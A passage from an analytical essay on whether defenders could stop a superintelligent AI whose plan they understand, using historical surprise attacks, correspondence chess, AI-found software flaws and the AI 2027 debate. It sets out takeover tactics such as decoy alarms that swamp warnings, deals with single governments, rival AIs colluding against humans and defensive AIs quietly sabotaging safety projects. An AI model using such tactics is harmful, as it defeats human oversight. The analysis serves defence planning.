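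Once officials had settled on this view, they interpreted new evidence to fit it. When border observers saw Hamas fighters practising attacks on mock tanks and border posts, senior officers decided that the fighters were keeping up their skills and morale. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that the military's own inquiry found nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" In the last weeks before the attack, the military did set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view, and that their further conclusions were not due until November.

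Some of the people who most needed to know about Hamas' plan had never heard of it. Intelligence officers found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022, but the chief of staff learned of it only after the war had begun. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody had briefed the head of the operations division either. On the night of the attack, he heard about unusual activity in Gaza at 2:30 a.m., five hours after the intelligence services first noticed it. The attack began at about 6:30, so he had only about four of the nine hours' warning.

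A committee of military experts later concluded that the surprise "did not result from a lack of intelligence", Israel National News reports. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, blame leaders for ignoring their analysts and moving intelligence resources away from Gaza. Jones and Pinfold put more weight on assumptions from the prime minister's office. The explanation may still change, because Israel had not held a state commission of inquiry by the third anniversary of the attack, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*.

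Knowing about this kind of mistake did not prevent it. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) points out that Israel had spent decades studying how Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973. The analyst had even cited the 1973 failure in her emails.

People who found an AI's plan might dismiss it for similar reasons. AI models write many imaginary plans in stories, tests and role-play. A plan to seize a power grid could look like one more of these, especially to experts who believed the model couldn't carry it out.

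### The German plan that changed

On 10 January 1940, a German aircraft crash-landed in neutral Belgium. An officer on board carried plans for Germany's invasion of the Low Countries, and Belgian soldiers caught him before he could burn them all. The Belgians alerted France and Britain, but the dates in the plans passed without an attack, and the alarm faded.

According to HistoryNet, Hitler was furious and told his generals to draw up another plan quickly. On 17 February he had breakfast with General Erich von Manstein, who wanted to make the main attack further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Melvin, in *Manstein and Sichelschnitt*, thinks this meeting changed world history. Historians disagree about how much the crash mattered, since Manstein had been arguing for this attack since the previous autumn and Hitler had never liked the original plan.

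The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, kept to his own plan, which sent the best Allied forces north into Belgium. Germany attacked on 10 May, came through the Ardennes and reached the Channel ten days later, cutting those forces off. France was out of the war in six weeks. A better guess about the route might not have saved it. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Frieser considers both sides' plans sound and argues that execution decided the campaign.

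A simple model shows how a leaked plan can lose its value. Suppose an attacker can choose between two routes, and the defenders can guard only one. The attack has a 20% chance of success on the guarded route and an 80% chance on the unguarded one.

| What each side knows | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Defenders don't know the route and have to guess | 50% |
| Defenders know the route, and the attacker doesn't know about the leak | 20% |
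| Attacker discovers the leak and switches, but defenders trust the old plan | 80% |
| Attacker discovers the leak, and defenders realise this and guess again | 50% |

The leaked plan helps the defenders a great deal as long as the opponent doesn't know about the leak. Once the opponent finds out, the plan no longer helps careful defenders, and it leaves trusting ones worse off than if they had never seen it.

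Germany took four months to attack by the new route, partly because it had to move whole armies. An AI whose plan was carried out entirely on computers might switch plans in minutes, and defenders who had just understood the first plan would have to start again. A leak would help them more if the plan depended on factories, shipments or people that the AI couldn't quickly replace.

### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

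Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 surprised the US government, even though it was reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She distinguished "signals", which pointed to the real attack, from "noise", the mass of wrong or conflicting information around them. The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes her conclusion that "there was as much noise as there were significant sounds".

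Some intelligence suggested Pearl Harbor as a target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* explains, and earlier false alarms had made America less vigilant. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. Officials in Washington had only fragments of Japan's plan, whereas Israeli officials later had the whole of Hamas's. The meaning of those fragments became much clearer after the attack.

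Even a good warning system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in any week is one in 1,000, and the system warns of 90% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, there would be about 100 attacks and 99,900 quiet weeks, so the system would raise about 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only 1.8% of the alarms would be true, so an official who ignored every alarm would usually be right.

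Responding to every alarm would still make sense if stopping an attack were worth more than about 57 times the cost of a response. That is easily true of an attack that could destroy a country. But people find it hard to treat the fiftieth alarm as seriously as the first, and expensive responses may lead them to switch the alarm system off.

Officials who wait for better evidence have less time to act on it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a formal model of this tradeoff to Pearl Harbor. An analyst has to decide whether to warn a leader now or wait until the situation is clearer, given how fast the crisis is moving.

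An AI could make this choice harder by deliberately causing harmless but suspicious events. If these set off alarms in half of all quiet weeks, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be true. This could work even if the AI hid its real preparations imperfectly and people could understand any alarm they had time to investigate.

### The Spanish conquests and the failure to act together

Defenders can also recognise a threat and still be unable to organise a response. In debates about AI, the usual examples are the Spanish conquests in the Americas. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites the conquistadors as people who gained dominance from fairly small advantages, with brains no different from those of the people they conquered. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the argument in more detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

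Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and by then they must have had a good idea of what Cortés wanted. But he found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, especially the Tlaxcalans, and returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Some city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs, while others tried to remain neutral or changed sides. The capital fell after an 11-week siege, and the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too.

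Together, the peoples of central Mexico could probably have beaten 1,000 Spaniards. But the Tlaxcalans had good reason to see the Aztecs as the more immediate threat, and helping to save them would not have guaranteed Tlaxcala's safety. Siding with the Spaniards made sense for Tlaxcala, but it helped bring about a conquest that was bad for nearly all the peoples of the region.

In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in an ambush in 1532. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, an army of some 40,000 stood nearby. Kokotajlo thinks the emperor's forces backed away partly because they were afraid of getting him killed. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish later installed as a puppet ruler, knew his opponents much better when he rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital,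 and his followers gradually lost heart.

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only moderately better technology and strategy. He attributes the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy to experience from earlier conquests, which their opponents lacked. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

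Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan as Spanish resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived when Cortés was already well into his campaign, that it also killed his local allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The last point is good, but the first two don't settle the matter for Mexico. Many Spaniards were immune, and the epidemic killed the new Aztec emperor within months of the Spanish retreat, just when he needed to hold his alliances together. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire before Pizarro reached Atahualpa.

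Local allies made up about 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, so it is more accurate to say that a few hundred Spaniards joined a large revolt, helped to lead it and took most of the benefit. Saying that they defeated the Aztecs is misleading. This history supports a different fear that Kokotajlo also raises, which is that an AI might advise one group of humans in a struggle against others and end up as the real ruler.

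The role of luck is harder to judge. Kokotajlo thinks that three such successes from one small part of Europe can't be a coincidence. Before he had heard of Afonso, he had also predicted that he would find a similar story from the same period. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513. The conquests are evidence that a small force can win in this way, but looking only at the three famous cases makes such wins seem more common than they were.

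Any defence that needs several governments to act together against an AI would have the same weakness. If it needed five, and each had an independent 80% chance of joining, all five would join only about a third of the time. The AI could lower those odds by offering one government a separate deal.

### When knowing the plan helped

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's naval messages, which described a coming attack on a place called "AF". They believed AF was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific, but some officers in Washington doubted it. To test this, the base sent an uncoded radio message saying its fresh-water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water.

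Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, trusted his codebreakers and sent three aircraft carriers to wait near Midway. On 4 June their aircraft wrecked all four of the attacking fleet's carriers. The Americans lost one carrier in the battle, and they were also lucky, because their dive bombers arrived while the Japanese fighters were busy with other aircraft.

The Americans had settled their main doubt with a simple test instead of continuing to argue. Japan didn't know about the leak, so it kept to its plan. Nimitz had the authority to act and carriers that could get there in time. Without the carriers, he would probably have lost the island even though he understood the Japanese plan.

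The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 were less successful. For months the United States and Britain had warned publicly that Russia was preparing to attack, and had published intelligence they would normally have kept secret, but Russia invaded anyway. French and German officials had doubted that it would, President Volodymyr Zelensky had publicly played down the danger to avoid panic, and Ukraine ordered general mobilisation only after the attack began.

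Still, the warnings gave Britain and other countries time to send anti-tank weapons, and gave Ukraine's allies time to prepare sanctions. Ukraine moved some of its aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles struck. American officials had also told Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv. Ukrainian forces damaged the runway, and Russia could not land its planned reinforcements there. Russia failed to take the capital, although nobody can say how much the warnings contributed.

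Publishing the intelligence showed Russia that others knew its plan. Revealing the same kind of knowledge before Midway would have been a serious mistake. It made more sense in 2022 because Russia couldn't quickly move well over 100,000 troops to a different starting point, and because Ukraine's allies needed convincing. Whether defenders should reveal what they know about a hostile AI's plan would likewise depend on how easily the AI could change it and how many other people the defenders needed to persuade.

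### Why foiled attacks are easy to miss

These cases don't show how often a known plan succeeds, because people study disasters far more than attacks that came to nothing. Suppose defenders discover 100 plans and stop 90, and the other ten end in disaster. Historians and official inquiries may spend decades on the ten. Most of the 90 would leave little trace, perhaps a few arrests or an enemy who gave up. Someone who read all the histories could conclude that warnings almost never work, even though they had worked nine times out of ten.

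A cancelled attack can also look like a false alarm. If Russia had called off its invasion in February 2022, many people would have decided that American intelligence was wrong. Ynetnews reports that Hamas came close to carrying out Jericho Wall at least twice in the two years before it did, and that Israeli intelligence didn't notice at the time. It is unclear how a historian should count those occasions.

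Attackers add to the bias by choosing when to attack. They tend to call off an attack if the defenders look ready, so the attacks that take place are the ones for which defenders were least prepared. Good defences may therefore prevent many attacks that never enter the record.

### What human conflicts can tell us about AI

The Israeli case alone shows that understanding a plan is no guarantee of stopping it, so the selection problem does little to weaken that narrow claim. But the problem matters a great deal for estimating how likely an AI would be to win.

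Fewer of the cases also ended in final defeat than one might expect. Hamas achieved complete surprise but came nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage. Japan crippled much of the American battle fleet at Pearl Harbor but surrendered less than four years later. In both cases the stronger side survived the first blow and had time to use its much larger resources. France didn't have that time in 1940, because the Germans cut off its best troops before it could recover. A hostile AI would need a first blow that people couldn't recover from, or a way to keep ahead of them while they tried.

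Human conflicts probably understate the danger from AI in some ways. Hamas spent years developing its plan, and each of these attackers thought at about the same speed as the defenders. The gap in ability was also small. Cortés was not more intelligent than the Aztecs in the way a superintelligence would be more intelligent than us.

They overstate it in other ways. Cortés had his own soldiers and weapons, while an AI would at first depend on people for its computers and electricity. Its developers could also repeatedly test copies of it with fake plots to find out whether it would attack, which Israeli intelligence could not do with Sinwar.

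People facing an AI might also unite more easily than the peoples of Mexico did, because an AI that threatened everyone would give every country a reason to resist. But countries would have to agree that it threatened them all. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they expected to do better with him than under the Aztecs, and a government might think the same about an AI that offered to help it defeat a rival.

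## Whether defenders with their own AI could keep up

In most of the contests described so far, the losing chess players, generals and governments had only human minds to rely on. People in a conflict with a superintelligence would probably have other AI systems on their side, which could look for signs of a plan, explain it and respond as fast as the attacker moved. If these systems were nearly as good as the attacker, its speed and numbers might give it little advantage, and humanity's much larger supply of factories, weapons and money could decide the outcome. The prospect of such help is a better reason for confidence than the universality thesis, because it deals directly with the ways people lose to opponents they understand.

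### Speeding up human thought

David Deutsch argued in his interview with Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, "we can use that very computer or that very technology" to think just as fast ourselves. Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily.

Deutsch could mean that people would add the new hardware to their own brains. Physics may well allow this, but it would probably take a long time. The fast computer works as soon as its builders switch it on, but connecting it to a brain would require surgery, trials on volunteers and a far better understanding of how brains work. Deutsch's point that experiments take time applies to improving brains as much as to improving an AI's hardware.

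People could also use the fast computer as an assistant, without altering their brains. They could do this immediately, but it would speed up only the work they handed over. Officials would still need time to read the assistant's analysis and agree on what to do. Officials could save that time only by letting the assistant decide, and people's safety would then depend on how well it decides and whose interests it serves.

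### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, works out the argument in more detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains people's trust, covers much of the land with factories, and kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay much the same, even though people in the scenario have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

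Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately that they are infected, so they can stay away from others, could cut it by another factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would leave each case infecting at most one other person. But Buterin's range for the combined effect is 10 to 20, and with only a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others.

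These defences would avoid much of the response-time problem, because an air filter works whether or not anyone has noticed or understood an attack. They wouldn't have to work perfectly either. Buterin accepts that such a conflict would be extremely dangerous for people, but he thinks a high chance of its attack even partly failing could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Deterrence would work less well on an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon, since it would have less to lose.

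Buterin also expects developers eventually to use AI to find every serious flaw in their software before they release it, which would leave attackers with nothing important to exploit. He admits that most experts are less hopeful. But *AI 2027* imagines 100 million copies of an AI, each thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if even they couldn't produce secure software for essential systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

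Buterin's reply works only if some of those copies are helping the defenders. He lists three conditions without which a defence can fail before it begins. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to hack and disable everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He therefore opposes racing to build a single dominant AI, even a well-meaning one, and still favours slowing superintelligence development to give people more time.

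### Whether the defenders' AI would be good enough

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his comments on the essay, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with much of this. He accepted that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare quickly enough. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and he feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need an AI on humanity's side. He thought the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months.

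How much a six-month delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the amount of useful work an AI can do in a day doubles every year, a defender's AI that is six months behind can do about 71% as much as the attacker's, which may be enough. If it doubles every month, the defender's AI can do only one sixty-fourth as much. *AI 2027* describes a period in which AIs do most AI research and progress becomes very fast, so the same delay would be much more dangerous there than it is now.

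Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month gap seems fine because building physical infrastructure takes years. He is probably right about plans that need new factories or fleets of robots. His reply is less convincing for an attack on computer networks, which might be over before the defender's AI caught up.

Defenders may also fail to build things that are well within their ability. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures are technically possible but unrealistic to deploy soon. A company can profit from a more capable AI straight away, while filters and sensors against an attack that may never come have fewer buyers.

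### Whether the helpers would be on the defenders' side

An AI may be capable of stopping an attack and still choose not to. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo thinks the leading AIs would then be the only ones able to develop the best defences. They could run many impressive safety projects and quietly neglect the few that might stop them.

Davidson proposed a way to test whether an AI is holding back defensive ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could try to train the behaviour away. This could catch an AI that withheld ideas people can think of themselves, but it wouldn't help if only the AI was likely to think of the crucial idea.

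Kokotajlo's main doubt was whether people would act on the evidence. He argued that outside experts could already list things OpenAI should do to avoid gathering too much power, and that OpenAI would not be doing most of them. Some people would call that sinister, while others would see an ordinary disagreement about priorities. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that pressure from nearly everyone works better than pressure from a few campaigners. Kokotajlo agreed that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different position from the one he had been imagining, whose leaders trusted it.

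Having several AIs from different companies might offer some protection. Suppose there are five and each has a 70% chance of being loyal. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one is loyal. If the AIs are either all loyal or all disloyal, the chance is 70%, the same as with a single AI. The researcher Abram Demski thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

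Holden Karnofsky objects to relying on a balance of power because AIs belonging to rival companies and governments might side with one another against all their owners. Defenders would then be facing the AIs they had counted on for help. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that dividing AI among many owners wouldn't help in that case, and that the outcome would depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans.

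Kokotajlo's readers disagreed about whether rival AIs would unite against humanity. Finnveden expected several hostile superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the resources. Another reader suggested that one of them might do better by helping humans defeat the others, in return for perhaps 80% of all future resources instead of a third. If three AIs were certain to win together, one of them should prefer the human offer only if it and the humans had more than a 42% chance of winning, since 80% of 42% is about a third. The AI would also have to believe that humans would keep their side of the deal. A third reader, Thane Ruthenis, objected that humans could never enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

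Defenders' AI could therefore cancel out a superintelligence's advantages only under four conditions:

- It must be close enough to the attacker in ability.
- It must be loyal to the defenders.
- It must be able to act in time, which in a fast conflict means without waiting for human approval.
- Defence must not be much harder than attack.

### Chess with engines on both sides

Correspondence chess meets these conditions about as well as any real contest. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to consult engines, and they have days to consider each move and decide whether to accept an engine's suggestion. They can all run the same leading programs on powerful home computers, and a player's engine never secretly helps the opponent.

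The federation's 33rd world championship final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025, and 126 of its 136 games were drawn. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten games were won only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who won against Dronov drew all their other games and shared the title. The remaining six drew all their games, including the ones against him.

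Draws were much rarer when players had no engines. The table combines Tani's result with records from the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| World championship final | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| 1st (1950–53) | 22 of 85 (26%) |
| 10th (1978–84) | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| 20th (2004–11) | 71 of 105 (68%) |
| 30th (2017–19) | 127 of 136 (93%) |
| 31st (2019–22) | 121 of 136 (89%) |
| 32nd (2020–22) | 119 of 136 (88%) |
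| 33rd (2022–25) | 126 of 136 (93%) |

The small dip in the 32nd final is mostly due to one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. Only four of the other games had a winner. The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers couldn't find the usual 17 who were qualified and willing. By August 2026 just over half the games had finished, and all were draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), the correspondence grandmaster Nickel says that about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn. He was about to test a scoring system that distinguishes between draws, for instance by giving extra credit to the player with more pieces left.

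This is strong evidence for the defenders. Someone who would lose almost every game to an engine can expect to draw with the help of an equally good one. If even one game in 40 normally had a winner, a run of 126 draws would happen only about 4% of the time. Even at that rate, a player would have only a one-in-80 chance of losing a given game. But the chance of getting through 100 such games without a loss would be only about 28%, so very strong defence may not be enough against an opponent who can keep trying.

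Defending is also unusually easy in chess. The players start level, and a small advantage usually isn't enough to win. Organisers of engine championships often start games from deliberately unbalanced positions, because otherwise nearly every game would be a draw. Even a player whose engine was 46 Elo points weaker, the most that Stockfish gained between versions 17 and 18, would be expected to score about 43%.

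Small advantages matter more when they compound. If two sides start with equal computing power, and one side's grows by 11% a month while the other's grows by 10%, the first will have 1.7 times as much after five years. And if attackers only have to break something while defenders have to protect everything, the defenders may lose even with equally capable AI.

### What the human still adds

Correspondence players once did much more than approve an engine's moves. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes some of his older games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one, a well-known opening book recommended a line that won a pawn, and engines of the time also rated it highly. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw despite the extra pawn. He chose a different endgame, which the engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to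 evaluate, and won. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new move that seemed at first glance to lose a piece. He had thought of the move himself and then checked it by computer.

By his world championship final, which began in 2020, this had become far harder. In one game Edwards needed his opponent to push a particular pawn three squares, one at a time, and it took him 37 moves to force the first step. He thought he could force the second too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for the opponent to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. He says one of his wins in the final came from a clerical error. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be to spot small advantages that take very long manoeuvres to exploit.

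In the 2000s, people could also still improve on engines in faster games. Entrants in eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 could use any computers they liked, and each player had an hour or more per game. Two American amateurs won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, say that human-engine teams in these events outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

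The quality of the moves gives a less clear picture. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and almost as many by engines playing alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) reports that the teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move. Their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines', but the engines with the smallest mistakes had played with more time per game, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the teams. Still, the teams' advantage was modest even then, and engines have become far stronger since.

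Shoresh and Loewenstein also tested whether people know when to overrule a machine. They paired Leela with a program that imitates human players, and found that a team could gain a lot by switching between them at the right moments. A chess expert could identify only a small part of these moments, and a network they trained without any chess expertise did better. A machine may therefore be better than a person even at deciding when to use the human's judgment.

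AI as capable as the attacker's could therefore protect people very well while leaving them little to do. In chess, people would lose only the enjoyment of playing, because everyone knows the engine's goal. In a war or a financial crisis, people would still have to decide what they wanted, and they would need a way to check that their AI was pursuing it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

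Computer security is a more realistic test, because attackers and defenders already use AI and a defender can't settle for a draw. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before attackers had a model of similar ability, which is close to what Buterin had in mind.

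Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. The makers of the Firefox web browser found and fixed 271 flaws while testing it. Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, who had patched 75. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it was still early in that period, but several had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

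The gap between finding flaws and fixing them was still large in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 37,966 findings in open-source projects, Anthropic's public register marked only 217 as fixed, or about 0.6%. VulnCheck adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

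These figures make the results look worse than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard and found a higher patch count.

| Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

By this count, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so the proportion may have doubled. These numbers exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products.

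Many of the findings also turn out to be unimportant or wrong. The outside firms judged 94.2% of those they checked to be real, but that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed as minor. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to judge the May results. Both main sources have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells AI models and VulnCheck sells data about flaws.

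Nobody disputes that people were the bottleneck. In October Anthropic said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and that it could not check them any faster. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left much of the checking to them. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this faster pace largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code.

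A patch protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack, which shortens the safe period after disclosure. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that developers need to release patches faster. A hospital that waits for a quiet weekend to update its computers may be taking a bigger risk than it would have a few years ago.

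### How the balance changes when both sides improve

Giving attackers and defenders equally good AI would often change the balance between them. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled land invasions and cyberattacks and showed that equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, an army with very few soldiers can't cover its border, so an invader can walk through a gap. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

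A simple model shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker needs a flaw that the defenders have missed. For any single flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defenders don't is p(1 − p), so the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20.

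This assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find before the attacker can use it. The last column of the table shows what happens if they fix only nine in ten.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |
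| 99.9% | 2% | 88% |

When both sides search badly, the attacker probably finds nothing. As both improve, the attacker starts finding flaws that the defenders have missed. When both are almost perfect, the defenders have already found every flaw the attacker could find. Buterin's optimism about the long run fits the bottom of the middle column. The danger comes earlier, when a moderate improvement on both sides can make defenders much less safe.

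The last column shows why slow patching is a serious problem. If defenders leave one flaw in ten unfixed, near-perfect searching hardly helps them, because an attacker whose search is also near-perfect will find the flaws they left. Open-source maintainers had patched far fewer than nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic reported.

The model is pessimistic in some respects. A usable flaw doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since a well-designed system can contain the damage. Attackers and defenders with similar AI would tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who find them first. But defenders can't count on this overlap if the attacker's AI is better than theirs.

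### When the defender's AI helps the attacker

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, Futurism reported in November. They had held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

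The AI tool involved in the Binance theft was one of the company's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the only new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He argued that the other steps needed no AI.

The debate about whether AI helpers would stay loyal usually concerns AIs with goals of their own. But outsiders can also turn an AI tool without hostile goals against its owner, as they did at Binance. A superintelligence might do the same to many of the systems defenders rely on. Suppose an organisation uses 100 AI tools and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of hijacking each one during a year. The attacker would then have a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. Adding AI tools helps defenders respond but also increases the number of systems they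 must protect.

One theft doesn't show that AI makes companies less safe overall. Binance may have stopped other attacks with AI and had no reason to announce it. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this received far less attention than the theft.

### How much authority to give the helpers

A defensive AI that has to wait for human approval may respond too slowly, but one that can act alone does more damage if somebody hijacks it or it turns out to be disloyal. Suppose an organisation has a 5% chance of facing a serious attack in any year, and its AI stops 30% of these attacks if it waits for approval and 90% if it acts alone. The organisation's yearly chance of disaster would then be 3.5% with the AI that waits and 0.5% with the AI that acts alone, as long as the latter stays loyal.

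If the independent helper could itself cause a disaster, it would be the better choice only if the chance of that were below about 3% a year. The limit is so low because serious attacks are rare, while a disloyal helper can do harm in any year. If an attack were certain, the organisation could accept a risk of more than 60%. So even if defenders are right to withhold authority from the helper in peacetime, they may be wrong to keep withholding it once a conflict has begun, and they may not notice the change in time.

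Defenders can reduce this problem by letting an AI helper act alone only when people can undo the action. For example, a bank's AI could delay a suspicious transfer without asking anyone, but a person would have to approve sending the money. If the AI makes a mistake or an attacker gains control of it, the result is an annoying delay instead of a large loss. An attacker might still cause harm by making it delay thousands of legitimate payments, so the bank would need a quick way to switch the AI off.

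This solution has limits because some effective responses, such as destroying a factory, can't be undone, and others cause lasting harm even if people reverse them within hours. For example, cutting off a region's electricity could stop a hostile AI's computers but also kill patients who depend on machines.

### Defences that don't depend on a helper

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They recommend relying more on societal resilience, society's general ability to withstand harm, which they regard as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also urge governments to reform their institutions.

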